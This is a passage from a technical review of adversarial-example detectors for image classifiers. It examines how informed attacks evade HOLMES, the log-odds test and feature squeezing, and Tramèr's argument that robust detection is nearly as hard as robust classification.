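| Network after 25 rounds | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Every rate in the last column is below 5%, so the detectors flagged adversarial examples less often than clean images. Training a detector on the new attack helped only until the attacker adapted to that detector.

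Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from one classifier, one dataset and a small detector with two hidden layers of 100 units. But the detector still failed after 25 rounds, which suggests that the problem was not just a shortage of suitable training examples.

An attacker trying to imitate clean logits must match 1,000 values on ImageNet instead of ten on CIFAR-10, but also has more pixel values to change. A CIFAR-10 image has about 307 pixel values per logit, and an ImageNet image sized for Inception v3 has about 268. If the detector reads only the 20 largest logits, the attacker has about 13,400 pixel values for each logit it checks. This count ignores how strongly each pixel affects the logits, but it suggests that top-k selection could make an informed attacker's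 task easier.

### The informed attacks on HOLMES

Wen claims that HOLMES is robust to informed attackers, based on tests with two kinds of attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wen tried neither attack on ImageNet, where HOLMES relies entirely on top-k detectors.

In the first, the attacker tries to fool the classifier and one of the three detectors at the same time.

| Result | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
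| Fooled the classifier | 31.44% | 65.39% |
| Fooled the chosen detector | 89% | 92.25% |
| Fooled both | 20.44% | 57.65% |
| Examples that fooled both but were caught by majority vote | 97.88% | 87.53% |

Taken together, the last two rows mean that only about 0.4% of attempts on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10 fooled the classifier and also got past the majority vote. But the attacker targeted only one detector, so the other two could still form a majority and flag the image. When Wen tried to fool more than one detector, the attack ran out of steps before finding a solution.

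The attack appears to have been weak. The ordinary CW attack fooled the same MNIST classifier every time, but the adapted version fooled it less than a third of the time. Its successful examples also needed an average change of 11.06, compared with 1.23 for the ordinary attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points out that even a change of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed that much change could replace one clean digit with another, which the detectors would rarely flag.

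An attack may fail because it was poorly designed, not because the detector is strong. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector that switches off random units, it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They worked out why the attack had failed and changed its objective, and the new version succeeded 98% of the time. Wen's failure to fool two detectors at once is therefore weak evidence that fooling both is impossible.

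The second attack raises κ, the CW confidence setting, above the value of 0 that Wen used to train the detectors. The table gives detection rates under the majority rule, before and after retraining on examples with κ = 12, the highest value tested.

| κ in the attack | MNIST, original | MNIST, retrained | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.67% | 100% | 93.78% | 100% |
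| 8 | 81.22% | 99.88% | 54.11% | 99.67% |
| 12 | 43.11% | 99.44% | 36.33% | 99.56% |

Retraining restored detection almost completely but slightly raised the false alarm rate. Wen does not report by how much, which matters because the rate on CIFAR-10 was already 9.19% before retraining.

The attacker in this test did not adapt to the retrained detectors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets out the usual standard that if developers change a defence after a test, an informed attacker must be able to adapt to the new version. The high detection rates after retraining do not meet that standard, because they were measured against an attack the detectors had already been trained to detect.

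Wen's own results suggest that an attacker might evade a retrained detector by raising κ. Detectors retrained at κ = 6 caught 99.56% of adversarial CIFAR-10 examples at that setting, but only 72.45% at κ = 12. Wen argues that raising κ further would make the changes visible, and on MNIST the average change had about doubled by κ = 12. This limit may not apply to colour pictures. Hosseini and colleagues used κ = 50 on CIFAR-10, kept every pixel change within about 3% of the range of possible values, and still fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The two classifiers may have logits on different scales, so the values of κ are not strictly comparable.

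### Whether several detectors are harder to fool

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining detectors makes them harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, they combined three detectors that had not been designed to work together. One uses the pixels, another uses the classifier's inner layers, and the third uses kernel density. The combined system flagged an image if any of the three did, like the "any" rule in HOLMES.

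The attack still succeeded against all three detectors combined. The average L2 change rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with them, but the changes remained invisible. To find out why combining the detectors helped so little, He and colleagues made adversarial examples against one detector at a time and tested them on the others.

| Attack aimed at | Also fooled pixel detector | Also fooled inner-layer detector | Also fooled kernel density |
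|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | – |

Fooling either of the first two detectors nearly always fooled the third, so the third was rarely an additional obstacle for an attacker.

Feature squeezing, which was designed as a combination, had the same problem. On MNIST, fooling a detector that combined two kinds of simplification required an average change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for reducing the number of grey levels alone. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector required a smaller change than colour reduction alone, 0.60 compared with 0.95. The successful CIFAR-10 adversarial examples even had lower suspicion scores than clean images, averaging 0.168 compared with 0.225.

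These results conflict with Wen's, where examples that fooled one detector rarely fooled the others. Perhaps the large changes in Wen's examples made them easy for the other detectors to recognise. This seems more likely than unusual diversity among the HOLMES detectors, which all use the same logits. Wen and colleagues also attacked all their detectors together, as an informed attacker would, but their experiment does not cover top-k detectors.

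### Later attacks on the ImageNet detectors

By 2020, most developers were testing their detectors against some kind of informed attacker. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 published defences, nearly all of which had passed such a test. Stronger attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. Two of the defences were detectors whose developers had reported good results on ImageNet.

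Tramèr and colleagues attacked the log-odds test of Roth and colleagues, which compares an image's logits with and without added noise. On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 71.4% against an attacker who knew about the test. An attack that imitated the logits of a clean image from another class reduced this to 17%. When the attack also accounted for the added noise, the test detected none of the adversarial examples, all of which fooled the classifier. Hosseini and colleagues had independently developed a very similar attack, with results that agree with these.

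With ten kinds of noise, the test caught only 10% of the examples from the first attack, fewer than it caught with one kind. Adding kinds of noise adds comparisons, as adding classes does, so each comparison has to be less sensitive to keep the false alarm rate the same.

The other detector, by Yu and colleagues, uses noise and gradient steps. It had already missed many informed attacks in its developers' own ImageNet test, and Tramèr and colleagues got past it with an attack designed for it. They stress that no single attack worked on all 13 defences, so a detector that survives the standard attacks may still fail against one designed for it.

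The successful attacks on the log-odds test and feature squeezing were on small datasets, so they do not prove that the same detectors would fail on ImageNet. But the developers' ImageNet results are little evidence that the detectors would withstand informed attackers there. Against unaware attackers, the log-odds test had done nearly as well on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, yet informed attackers still defeated it on CIFAR-10.

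### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr shows how to judge claims about a detector's robustness without designing a new attack. A detector is robust on an image if it accepts and correctly labels the clean image, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. Tramèr proves that one can turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust up to ε/2.

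The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

Suppose an attacker has moved a bee photograph by at most ε/2. The search covers another ε/2, so every image it finds is within ε of the original. The detector either rejects those images or labels them "bee". The search range also includes the original photograph, which the detector accepts, so the search always finds at least one accepted image. The classifier therefore returns "bee".

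The search is usually far too slow to run. If ε is 2/255, each number in the image can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same. A 299 × 299 colour photograph therefore has up to 3^268,203 possible versions, a number with about 128,000 digits. The result is still useful because it relates claims about a detector to research on robust classification, where researchers have a better idea of what is achievable.

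The proof works for any number of classes. It does depend on these conditions:

- The distance must obey the triangle inequality, as L0, L2 and L-infinity do. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, a visible sticker added to an image, does not.
- The detector must withstand every possible change within ε. A good result against a few fixed attacks is not enough.
- The classifier may use unlimited computation when it labels an image, but it needs no more training data than the detector.

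Anyone who calls a detection claim implausible must also assume that extra computation alone would not produce a much more robust classifier. Tramèr cites evidence that robustness is limited mainly by training data, but acknowledges that the question is open.

Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors. To estimate the accuracy that each one implies, he subtracted its false alarm rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. He then compared this with the accuracy of classifiers trained to withstand attacks, at half the distance. The five ImageNet results were:

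| Detector | Limit on the change (ε) | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Robust classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| NIC | L-infinity, 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| Attribution-based detector | L-infinity, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| Principal component detector | L-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Noise and gradient steps | L-infinity, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

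The principal component detector, which relied on blank borders in MNIST, would imply more than twice the robust classifier's accuracy. Yu and colleagues' detector implies only slightly more accuracy than the classifier achieved, because the estimate appears to use their result for informed attackers. Most of the other developers tested only fixed attacks, so the table shows what would follow if their results held for every attack.

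The same calculation applies to the log-odds test, which Tramèr included only for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the test had a false alarm rate of 0.8% and missed 0.2% of attacks, using a ResNet-101 classifier with an error rate of 23%. These figures imply an accuracy of 76% at a distance of 1/255, compared with 55% for the robust classifier.

The robust ImageNet classifiers in the table date from 2019. Newer ones may have closed the 13-point gaps for feature squeezing and NIC, so a similar claim made in 2026 would need to be compared with current classifiers at the same distance. To match the claim for the principal component detector, newer classifiers would still need 76% accuracy at 5/255, up from 30% in the table.

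A detector can also look plausible by this measure and still fail. On CIFAR-10, the log-odds test implied an accuracy of at least 66%, below the 79% that robust classifiers had reached, but attackers who knew about the test evaded it completely.

NIC's results allow a rough comparison between ten classes and 1,000. On CIFAR-10, they implied an accuracy of at least 96%, 11 points above the best robust classifier's 85%. On ImageNet, the gap was 13 points, although the limit on the change to an image was half as large. If NIC's results are too good to hold against informed attackers, this was already apparent with ten classes.
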